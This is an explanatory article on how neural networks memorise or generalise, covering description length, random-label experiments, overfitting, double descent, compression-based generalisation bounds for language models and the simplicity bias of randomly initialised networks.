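# Memorisation and generalisation in large neural networks, and whether training alone produces compact internal models

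## What memorising, generalising and compactness mean for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. A network can fit its examples by storing them (memorisation) or by learning structure that also holds for new examples (generalisation). Most networks do some of both. The balance affects whether a language model will reproduce a book from its training data and whether a high test score reflects skill or recall. It also matters for theory, where a common expectation is that a network under enough pressure to predict well will end up with a compact model of whatever produced its data. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a version of this expectation "representational optimism" and doubt it.

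### Parameters, loss and held-out data

A neural network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, or weights. A typical network arranges simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The output of the last layer is the prediction. A small network used for teaching may have a few hundred parameters, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

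The loss is a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training data, and gradient descent is the usual method for lowering it. The training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Training pressure is the influence that lowering the loss has on the parameters. Penalties, the design of the network and the choice of data are separate influences, even though they act at the same time.

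A low loss on the training data is weak evidence of success. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who has tasted a sample of mangoes and wants a rule for telling good ones from bad by colour and softness. The training error is the fraction of those mangoes that the rule gets wrong. A bare list of the tasted mangoes has zero training error but is useless for judging a new one. The shopper would rather know the probability that the rule misjudges the next mango from the same market, but nobody can compute that directly. Practitioners therefore train on one part of their data, the training set, and use the rest, the test set, only to estimate the error on fresh cases. The difference between the training error and the error on fresh cases is the generalisation gap.

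### A table and a rule

Arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours lets us measure the contrast. Adding two numbers modulo 97 means adding them as usual and subtracting 97 if the result is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Each number runs from 0 to 96, so there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. One way to answer them is to store every answer in a table. Each answer is one of 97 values and takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so the table needs about 62,000 bits. Another way is to store the procedure, which can be written in a common programming language as (a+b)%97. That is eight characters, or 64 bits.

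If training covers every question, the table and the procedure give the same answers, so their outputs can't tell us which one a network has learned. If training covers only a random half of the questions, the table has no entries for the other half, while the procedure still answers all of them.

A network can also fall between memorising every answer and learning to add. If it used only the fact that a + b equals b + a, it could cover every question with a table of 4,753 entries. After training on half the questions, it would get roughly half of the unseen ones right, because it would have stored the same sums with the numbers swapped. A middling test score can therefore come from a table that uses this symmetry, even if nothing in the network performs addition.

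### Prediction as compression

The comparison in bits also applies to prediction in general. If a model assigns probability p to an outcome, an ideal code records that outcome in −log₂ p bits. A fair coin flip takes 1 bit, an answer with probability 1/97 takes 6.6 bits, and an answer with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, adds up these code lengths. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the record of the data for a reader who already has the model.

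That last condition hides a cost. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the questions, and Alice must send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code she first sends a model, then the answers encoded with the model's help. The description length is the sum:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

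Suppose the data are 1,000 different sums modulo 97, and a clerk wrote down ten of the answers wrongly. The table below lists Alice's options. In the second row, she assigns probability 0.99 to the rule's answer and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 96 values, so each of the clerk's errors takes about 13 bits to encode.

| What Alice sends as the model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
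|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every answer equally likely) | 0 | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| The rule | 64 | 147 | 211 |
| The rule and a list of the ten exceptions | 230 | 0 | 230 |
| A table of all 1,000 answers | 6,600 | 0 | 6,600 |

Memorising moves bits from the data column to the model column. The full table moves all of them without reducing the total. The list of exceptions removes 147 bits from the data column and adds 166 to the model column, though a more efficient code for the list would about break even. We should expect no saving, since the clerk's slips have no pattern to exploit. The loss, however, counts only the data column. By that measure the plain rule does worse than both models that memorise, which tie at zero although one is nearly thirty times as long as the other.

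The same thing happens in real networks. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, worked with strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They started from a small network that reproduces the source of these strings perfectly. The network takes 139 bits to write down, and encoding the training strings with it takes another 1,532. Then they let an evolutionary search alter the network to lower the loss, with no penalty for complexity, only a generous upper limit. The resulting network took 430 bits and encoded the training strings in 1,488, so it was 291 bits longer but saved only 44 bits of data. It could fit the training strings better than their true source only by fitting accidents of the sample. On the test strings it assigned zero probability to some correct symbols, which made its loss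 infinite. After the researchers corrected the zeros, its loss was still 13 per cent above the optimum. When the search instead minimised the combined length of the network and the encoded data, the best network stayed at 139 bits.

The number of bits needed to describe a model depends on the language used to describe it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a successful compression gives only an upper bound on it.

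The crudest upper bound on a network's description length is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, which is usually far too high. Prequential coding avoids writing down the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this suits networks whose parameter count is a poor guide to their complexity. In this scheme, Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends each example encoded with the current network's predictions, and both then train on it. At the end, Bob has the trained network without having been sent any weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area between the loss curve and its final level to estimate roughly how much information the network absorbed during training.

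Data can also have a short description that no efficient method can find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet a network training on it could lower its loss only by storing it. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer with limited computing time. Among the programs that run within that limit, they choose the one that minimises the total length of the program and the data encoded with it. The length of the program measures structure, and the length of the encoded data measures noise. They estimate that structure makes up a tiny fraction of the information in web text, chess games and small images, and that over 99 per cent of the image data is noise. If these estimates are right, a network with the same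 computing limit could remove most of the bits in such datasets from its training loss only by memorising them.

### Three senses of "compact"

People who call a network's solution compact may mean that it computes a simple function, that its weights have a short description, or that it reuses one mechanism across many cases. These properties often occur together, but the only guaranteed link is that weights with a short description compute a simple function, because the network with those weights is itself a short program for that function. Weights without a short description can also compute a simple function, and reuse neither guarantees nor follows from either of the other properties.

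A function is simple if some short program maps the same inputs to the same outputs, as is the case for addition modulo 97. This definition depends only on behaviour, so by this standard a network that has memorised all 9,409 answers is as simple as a network that adds, because both compute the same function.

A short description of the weights is a stronger requirement. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One transformer, trained with an explicit penalty on description length, fitted its training data perfectly but took about 2.8 million bits to describe and scored 60 per cent on strings longer than those in training. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the description took about 870 bits and the network scored 100 per cent. This solution also scored far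 better on the training objective, but training from a random start did not reach it.

Neither the number of weights in a network nor their size measures its description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curve sin(αx), which has only one parameter but can sort any number of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way, because the digits of α can encode the grouping. Abudy and colleagues point out that a smaller weight can take more bits to write. The value 0.1 is the fraction 1/10, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000. In principle, the digits of one tiny weight could encode a whole corpus.

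The claim that a network reuses one mechanism is about its internal workings. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a modular-addition network that at first fits individual pairs without a general rule and later computes every answer with a single algorithm. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. They found that the network trained by gradient descent broke single concepts into disconnected and redundant pieces. The other network, which evolved on a website where visitors bred pictures, came much closer to having one piece per concept.

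Reusing a mechanism and having weights with a short description are also separate properties. Imagine a network with twenty identical adding circuits, each serving a different range of inputs. Its description is barely longer than that of a single circuit, because specifying a repeat takes few bits, but correcting an error in one circuit leaves the same error in the other nineteen. A network with one adding circuit and a million stored telephone numbers reuses its adder everywhere but still has a very long description. A compact internal model, in the full sense, is a mechanism that captures the structure behind the data in far fewer bits than the data and is used wherever that structure applies.

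### What the loss leaves open

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a model with two weights, x₁ and x₂, and one training example, which the model fits exactly when x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Every point on that line has zero loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along the direction (1, 2), because the gradient is always a multiple of that vector, so it stops at (1/5, 2/5), the point on the line nearest to the origin.

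Gradient descent reaches a different solution if each weight is written as the square of another number and the descent runs on those numbers instead. Each weight then moves at a speed proportional to its own size. From tiny equal starting values, the weight on x₂ grows while the weight on x₁ is still close to zero, and training ends near (0, 1/2). The example and the loss on the two weights are unchanged, and both solutions fit perfectly, but they give different predictions for new cases. For an input that involves only x₁, the earlier solution predicts 1/5 and this one predicts 0.

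The central question is therefore what selects a solution when several fit the training data equally well. The loss cannot, since it gives them all the same score. If training nonetheless tends to arrive at compact internal models, the tendency must come from somewhere else, and the candidates are few:

- The architecture, meaning the network's size and wiring, determines which functions the network can express and which of them it can express with small weights.
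- The initialisation, the values at which the parameters start, determines which solutions lie close by.
- The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into steps, determines the path downhill and so the place where it ends.
- Regularisation is any deliberate addition that favours some solutions, most commonly weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step unless the loss pushes back.
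- Limited training time favours whatever the network learns soonest.
- The data, through their amount, variety and order, determine which solutions fit at all and how much there is to gain from a rule.

Researchers call the combined effect of such influences inductive bias, and it need not favour the rule. A short training run, for example, can favour either the rule or a memorised table. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that networks often learn shared structure first because many training updates consistently strengthen a pattern that helps with many examples, while few strengthen an isolated fact. But when Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a transformer with weight decay on division modulo 97, it fitted the training questions in under 1,000 steps and could answer unseen ones only after about 79,000, so stopping early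 would have left it with the table.

The influences also interact. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) shows this in ordinary curve fitting with more coefficients than data points. Gradient descent settles on small coefficients, and terms that take large values on the data need only small ones. The choice of terms (the "architecture" here) and the optimiser therefore together produce a preference for low-degree polynomials. The order of the data can matter as much. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but the resulting models were better at judging which side had the advantage, a task outside their training.

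Many explanations of why large networks generalise say that the bias is towards simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations are incomplete. The classical theorems concern collections of models. If a learner chooses from a sufficiently restricted collection, its training error will probably be close to its error on fresh cases, whichever model it picks. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model, which also depends on the language used to describe it. Whether a given bias helps then depends on the source of the data. In Zhao's example, (0, 1/2) is exactly right if only the second input matters, but the single training example contains no information about whether it does.

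## Networks that fit random labels

For decades, statisticians were usually advised to distrust models that could fit any data, because of the bias-variance trade-off. A model with too few parameters misses real structure, while one with too many fits chance patterns in its sample. Test error should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as models grow. Learning theory formalised this advice using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a collection can match random labels. If every possible labelling of the data is matched by some model in the collection, the classical theorem gives no guarantee of how well any of them will perform on new data.

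### The experiments of 2016

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether the image networks of the time could fit random labels. They used two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR10 (50,000 small training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes). They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks without retuning any settings.

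On CIFAR10, a small version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The CIFAR10 networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

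A random label from ten classes carries 3.3 bits, and a list of such labels cannot be compressed. The CIFAR10 network must therefore have stored about 166,000 bits about its random training labels, or a tenth of a bit per parameter. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and it scored 85.75 per cent on the test images. The two runs used the same loss, architecture and optimiser and differed only in their labels, so neither a low training loss nor a limit on what the network can express explains its accuracy on the test images.

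Neither run used explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the true labels with various regularisers. Among these, data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops, and dropout switches off random units during training.

| Regularisation | CIFAR10 test accuracy (%) | ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and weight decay (plus dropout on ImageNet) | 89.05 | 77.84 |
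| Augmentation only | 89.31 | 72.95 |
| Weight decay only | 86.03 | 67.18 |
| None | 85.75 | 59.80 |

Regularisation raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 18 percentage points, but guessing scores only 0.1 per cent, so the network kept most of its ability to generalise without regularisation. It also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels, although weight decay stopped another network, AlexNet, from fitting random labels on CIFAR10.

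Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line and sets one unit's threshold between each pair of neighbours, so that the unit responds only to examples beyond that point. The outgoing weights can then be set in order, each fitting the next example's label without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For CIFAR10 images cropped as in the experiments, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

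### Patterns before noise

A network that can store its data does not necessarily do so when the data contain patterns. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise instead of images, the errors were spread across the examples roughly as expected by chance. A network that stored each example separately should misclassify them all about equally often, so the uneven error rates on real images suggest that the network was using patterns that many images share.

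They then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 per cent of the training images. Accuracy on clean images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, and fell as it fitted the random labels. The learned function also became more complicated over this period, in that a tiny change to the pixels was enough to change the predicted class for a growing share of images. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. This qualifies the earlier result on regularisation, since a regulariser can hold back memorisation even when the network doesn't need it to generalise.

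### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

In Zhao's example with two weights, the optimiser determined which of many exact fits training reached. In a similar example, the input is x = (2, 1) and the target is y = 5, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit exactly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) again moves only along the direction of the input. With a suitable step size, the error halves at each step, and the weights pass through (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875) as they converge to (2, 1).

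The weights (0, 5) fit equally well but lie off that line. Their norm (length) is 5, while (2, 1) has a norm of about 2.2, the smallest of any exact fit. Zhang and colleagues show that, for linear models in general, if gradient descent starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest norm.

As before, this choice can be wrong. If y is really five times the second input, (0, 5) is correct and (2, 1) will fail on most new cases. The choice also depends on units. If we record the second input in units a tenth as large, the example becomes (2, 10) and the minimum-norm weights become about (0.10, 0.48). The first input's contribution to the prediction of 5 then falls from 4 to about 0.2, although only the units have changed.

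A small norm is also a poor guide to generalisation when comparing models that use different features. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues fitted the training labels exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a large fixed set of features. The model had a test error of 1.2 per cent without regularisation. Preprocessing the images with wavelet filters halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

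### When fitting noise does harm

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. A minimum-norm solution can interpolate and still predict well. For instance, a training set might have 100 examples, each with a label equal to 1 plus a random error. Every example has a shared feature equal to 1 and a private feature that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The minimum-norm solution gives the shared feature a weight of 100/101 times the average label, and each private weight makes up the difference between that and the example's label. A new example has its own private feature, whose weight is still zero, so the model predicts about 0.99 times the average label. The model has memorised every error, but the errors have little effect on its predictions for new examples. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

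Memorisation stops being benign if the private features are ten times as large, even with the same loss, optimiser and labels. Storing a label in a private weight then adds less to the norm, so the minimum-norm solution relies more on private weights. The shared weight drops to half the average label, and predictions for new cases are about half the correct value.

Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish benign overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which makes predictions useless, and tempered overfitting, in which fitting noise does lasting but limited damage. They found that many networks used in practice show tempered overfitting. A nearest-neighbour rule shows how this damage arises. It gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example, so if a tenth of the stored labels are wrong, about a tenth of its answers will repeat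 a wrong label.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) finds that all learners that interpolate store the same amount of label noise, measured in bits, but differ in how much of it affects predictions on new inputs. In one test, 4,096 training examples contained about 2,400 bits of label noise, and five learners fitted almost all of it. On new inputs, a full-depth decision tree had an error rate 13.1 percentage points higher than the best possible rule, while a random forest, which combines many trees, was 0.5 points higher. A purpose-built learner was 0.1 points higher. It looks up inputs it has seen before and, for all others, takes a majority vote among training examples that share the one informative feature.

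Compactness does not guarantee benign overfitting either. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, 2024) cites a proof by Manoj and Srebro that even the shortest program that fits noisy data exactly shows tempered overfitting. One reason is that a list of exceptions has to identify each mislabelled input, which takes many bits when there are many possible inputs. It can be shorter to specify a pseudorandom pattern of flips that happens to match the errors in the sample, but such a pattern also flips answers elsewhere. A short program generally has to leave some of the noisy labels unfitted to predict well.

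### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the textbook U. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. They called this double descent. At the peak, a linear model has about as many weights as examples, so typically only one setting fits, and it must reproduce every label error even if that takes enormous weights. Beyond the peak many settings fit, and a preference for small norms can pick a gentler one. (An account based on storage places the peak where the data outgrow the network's capacity.)

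More data can also push a model into the peak. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, held the number of features fixed and increased the number of examples. Test error rose as the two numbers approached each other. Nakkiran and colleagues had also found double descent in deep networks, as networks grew and as training went on. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes an example with ResNet18 image networks trained on CIFAR10 with 15 per cent of the labels made wrong.

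According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), double descent is most prominent when researchers add label noise, and weaker when they stop training early. Studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary training practice, including early stopping, may explain this. Double descent is good evidence that parameter counts are a poor measure of complexity, but it does not routinely occur when training large models.

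### The reply that none of this is mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already explains these results and that other models share them. A 150th-order polynomial, with a penalty that is stronger for higher-order terms, fits a smooth curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a method that predates modern deep learning, fits partly mislabelled CIFAR10 images exactly and, like the networks of Zhang and colleagues, loses test accuracy gradually as the share of wrong labels grows. Double descent had also appeared in the physics literature by 1989. Wilson's general approach is to use a "soft inductive bias", which allows every function but favours simple ones.

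That argument is a convincing answer to the claim that neural networks are unique, but it doesn't explain where a network's preference comes from. The polynomial's preference comes from a penalty that someone added, whereas Zhang and colleagues got good test accuracy with every explicit penalty removed. Wilson doubts that the optimiser is the main source. Networks generalise nearly as well when each training step uses the whole dataset instead of a small random batch, and even drawing weights at random until some give a low loss can produce competitive results. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference.

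The formal part of Wilson's case is a theorem about countable collections of models. Before seeing the data, we give each possible model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, every model in the collection satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where the test error is the expected error on fresh cases. The proof is short. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). We allow each model a chance of failure of δP(h), which adds up to at most δ over the whole collection. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the square root.

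A model that compresses to b bits can have the weight 2^(−b), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.693b. For one million bits, ten million examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is √(693,152 / 20,000,000), or about 0.19. A model with 5 per cent training error would have at most about 24 per cent test error, however many parameters it had before compression. For the CIFAR10 network with random labels, 166,000 bits and 50,000 examples make the bound on the gap at least 1.07. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as expected for a network that performs at chance.

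The theorem does not fully answer the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links generalisation to simplicity itself, because it holds for any weights assigned to models in advance, including weights that favour convoluted models. A short code helps because few models can have one, and the theorem does not establish whether training will find such a model.

### How tight the bounds are for language models

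Researchers have made the bound useful by finding better ways to compress trained networks. Wilson reports a bound from 2022 that guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how the researchers obtained this bound by training the network within a small subspace of its parameters and then rounding the weights coarsely.

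Non-vacuous bounds were harder to obtain for language models because early bounds treated each document as one example, and models have far more parameters than training documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead treated each token, the word or word fragment that a model predicts at each step, as an example. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for models in practical use. However, the guarantee is narrower, since it covers the loss on freshly drawn next tokens after contexts in the training text and does not extend to new documents.

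Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and gave a typical calculation, which assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computing, and 3 bits per parameter after compression. The gap is then bounded by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the training loss is about 2. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. The training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and the bound guarantees performance no worse than choosing among about 45.

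*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) now gives the tightest bounds for billion-parameter models. Like prequential coding, it describes a model by how to train it. Alice and Bob hold identical copies of a student model, which generates numbered candidate texts from a shared random seed. Alice also has a teacher model trained on real data. She sends Bob only the number of the candidate to train on, which she chooses so that the accepted texts follow the teacher's distribution. The message is short whenever student and teacher nearly agree, so unpredictable detail in the data does not lengthen it.

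With 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less as models grow. Using 1 bit in the calculation above gives a gap of roughly 0.7 nats instead of 1.8. This is still much larger than the measured gap, which is tiny when a model sees its data only once. The guarantee also applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher. The trends are still informative. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code length grew faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one epoch.

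These results support part of the expectation that training produces compact models. A billion-parameter model described in a billion bits is far smaller than the text it trained on. But a network can have a short description without reusing one mechanism, as with the twenty identical adding circuits.

### Better predictions inside memorising networks

A network that has memorised wrong labels may also contain much of the information needed to predict the right ones. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several image networks on partly random labels, in most cases until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. They then built a simple classifier from the outputs of a single layer. For each class, they found the subspace that captures most of the variation in the layer's outputs for training images with that label, right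 or wrong. The classifier assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the layer's output for that image.

The results were most striking for networks trained with random labels on 80 per cent of the images. On handwritten digits, the network scored 34 per cent on the test set, while the classifier, which had no access to the true labels, scored over 80 per cent using the network's later layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the figures were 25 and about 75 per cent. Across eight pairings of network and dataset, with 20 to 80 per cent of labels randomised, the classifier beat the network using at least one layer in every case but one.

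It could do this because the true label is still the most common one in each class after random relabelling. With ten classes and 80 per cent of labels redrawn, 28 per cent of the images of a 3 still have the label 3, while only about 8 per cent have each other label. A subspace summarises thousands of images, so individual wrong labels have little influence on it. The network's own output layers, by contrast, had been trained until they reproduced each wrong label.

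Some of this success may be due more to the images than to training, since handwritten digits are easy to tell apart. But the classifier often did better on a network's later layers than on the raw pixels, so training on mostly wrong labels had made the true classes easier to separate. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained networks on entirely random labels, then built classifiers for them using the true labels. These classifiers scored 95 per cent on the digits but only 4 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. The random labels held no information about the true classes, so the 95 per cent score shows only that the network had preserved differences between the images.

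The same weights can therefore hold both memorised labels and general patterns. In many of these networks, the same classifier on the later layers reproduced the corrupted training labels almost perfectly and also classified new images more accurately than the network did. This fits the order of learning that Arpit and colleagues observed: the network learns shared patterns early, and fitting noise later makes its answers worse without erasing those patterns. A poor test score is thus weak evidence that a network has learned no general structure. Finding such structure in a layer also does not establish a compact internal model in the full sense, because here the network's output did not use it on most new images.

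## Why randomly chosen networks compute simple functions

Zhang and colleagues' image networks generalised without any explicit penalty, so something else biased them towards learning patterns rather than storing examples. Part of that bias may exist before training begins. To check, researchers give a network random weights, note which function it computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones, even a crude search for weights that fit the data will usually find a simple function.

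### Seven binary inputs

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses a task small enough to measure this directly. The network takes seven binary digits as input and outputs a single binary digit. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each input. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network has ten hidden layers of 40 units and can compute all of them.

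The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. This frequency estimates the function's prior probability, the chance that the network computes it before training. To approximate each function's Kolmogorov complexity, they wrote out its 128 outputs in order and applied a method from file compression that counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string. A string of all zeros scores 7, while irregular strings can score well over 100.

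Earlier studies had found that random networks favour simple functions, but could not change the strength of this preference, so some other property might have explained why the networks generalised. In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues varied the preference in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. They drew the random weights from a bell curve and changed its standard deviation, σ. At σ = 1 the network is ordered, meaning that similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. At σ = 8 it is chaotic, and inputs that differ in a single digit drift apart until their outputs are almost unrelated. An appendix shows that in the limit of infinite width, depth and σ, all functions become equally likely.

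They then trained both networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training set. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing, and would have about a 1 in 220 billion chance of getting at least 58 of the 64 unseen inputs right. The ordered network did far better than the chaotic one on simple targets, but its lead shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on the most complex ones. The ordered network's most common answer was usually simpler than the target, while the chaotic network's answers were usually more complex.

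The two networks had the same architecture, loss, optimiser and data, and differed only in the spread of their starting weights. Training alone therefore did not produce the simple solutions. Mingard and colleagues attribute the preference for simple functions to the architecture, but they varied the initialisation, so the preference depends on both.

### Why the preference has to be exponential

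Even in the chaotic network, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. This bias is still too weak to outweigh the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

The number of functions of complexity K grows in proportion to 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights are as likely to give some function of complexity 20 as some function of complexity 120. The ordered network came close to this, with a nearly flat spread over complexities. If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, with probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a given function of complexity 120 is 2^90 (about 10^27) times less likely than a given function of complexity 20. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120, so random weights are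 about 1,000 times more likely to give one of those than one of complexity 20.

A flat spread is enough because the training data rule out almost all functions unrelated to the target. Such a function matches 64 binary labels by chance with probability 2^(−64), so the ones that match have a combined prior probability of at most about 2^(−64). A target of complexity 30 has a prior probability of roughly 2^(−30), which makes it many millions of times more likely than all the chance matches combined. A target of complexity 100 has a prior probability of roughly 2^(−100), so it is far less likely than the chance matches combined. The same would be true of every target if all functions were equally likely, because each would have a prior probability of 2^(−128).

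Mingard and colleagues used this reasoning to predict what trained networks would do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it fits the data. Grouping functions by complexity gives

P(K after m examples) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m

where P(K) is the share of random weights that give complexity K, and ε is the error rate of the best functions of that complexity. A function that is wrong on one input in eight, for example, fits 64 independently drawn examples about once in 5,000 tries. The formula contains nothing about gradient descent, yet it reproduced the main features of the complexities that trained networks reached, in both regimes and for several targets and training-set sizes.

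The preference cannot help on every target. Any prediction about an unseen input agrees with half of the 2^128 possible targets, so every learner averages 50 per cent over all of them. The ordered network's gains on simple targets must therefore be offset by worse-than-chance accuracy on others. Ard Louis, who led the study, suggests in an article for the University of Oxford that the success of neural networks in science reflects a similar simplicity in nature. That may be right, though researchers also tend to use and report on networks where they work.

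The network also does not favour every function that has a short description. With five inputs, the function whose outputs repeat the pattern 1001 never appeared in 100 million draws. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is easy to program, but the network can score below chance on unseen inputs. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so the inputs most similar to an unseen one all have the opposite label. Shaw and colleagues' transformer also failed to learn parity from a random start, although a very short solution existed.

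### Whether the result scales

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and doubted that much could be learned from it about real networks. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists study magnetism with a similarly simplified model, and that their small network could easily overfit, so the puzzle of why it generalises still fully applied. They also got similar results in the limit of infinitely wide networks and in an added test with 128 binary inputs.

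The evidence from image classification is less direct, because the systems are too large to count how often each function appears and the complexity measure was cruder, based on how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. When fully connected networks were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 images, test error rose as the networks were pushed towards chaos. The gap between more and less ordered networks narrowed when a quarter or half of the digit labels were corrupted, as it had with complex Boolean targets.

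The researchers also limit their claim to explaining why large networks generalise at all. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds. We can learn little from a network of this size about how a language model organises its knowledge internally, since the experiment measures only outputs.

### Architecture or gradient descent

If random weights already favour good solutions, gradient descent might just be a fast way to find one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training between 10,000 and a million networks per task and recording how each one labelled a fixed set of test examples. They compared how often training produced each labelling with the estimated probability that random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two agreed closely for several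 architectures, datasets and versions of gradient descent, even though the estimated probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. However, the estimates relied on a theory of infinitely wide networks.

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided that approximation by drawing random weights until some fitted the training data, a method they called Guess and Check. This is feasible only for tiny training sets, because a random function fits 16 binary labels about once in 65,000 tries, and each further label doubles the number of tries needed. They found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

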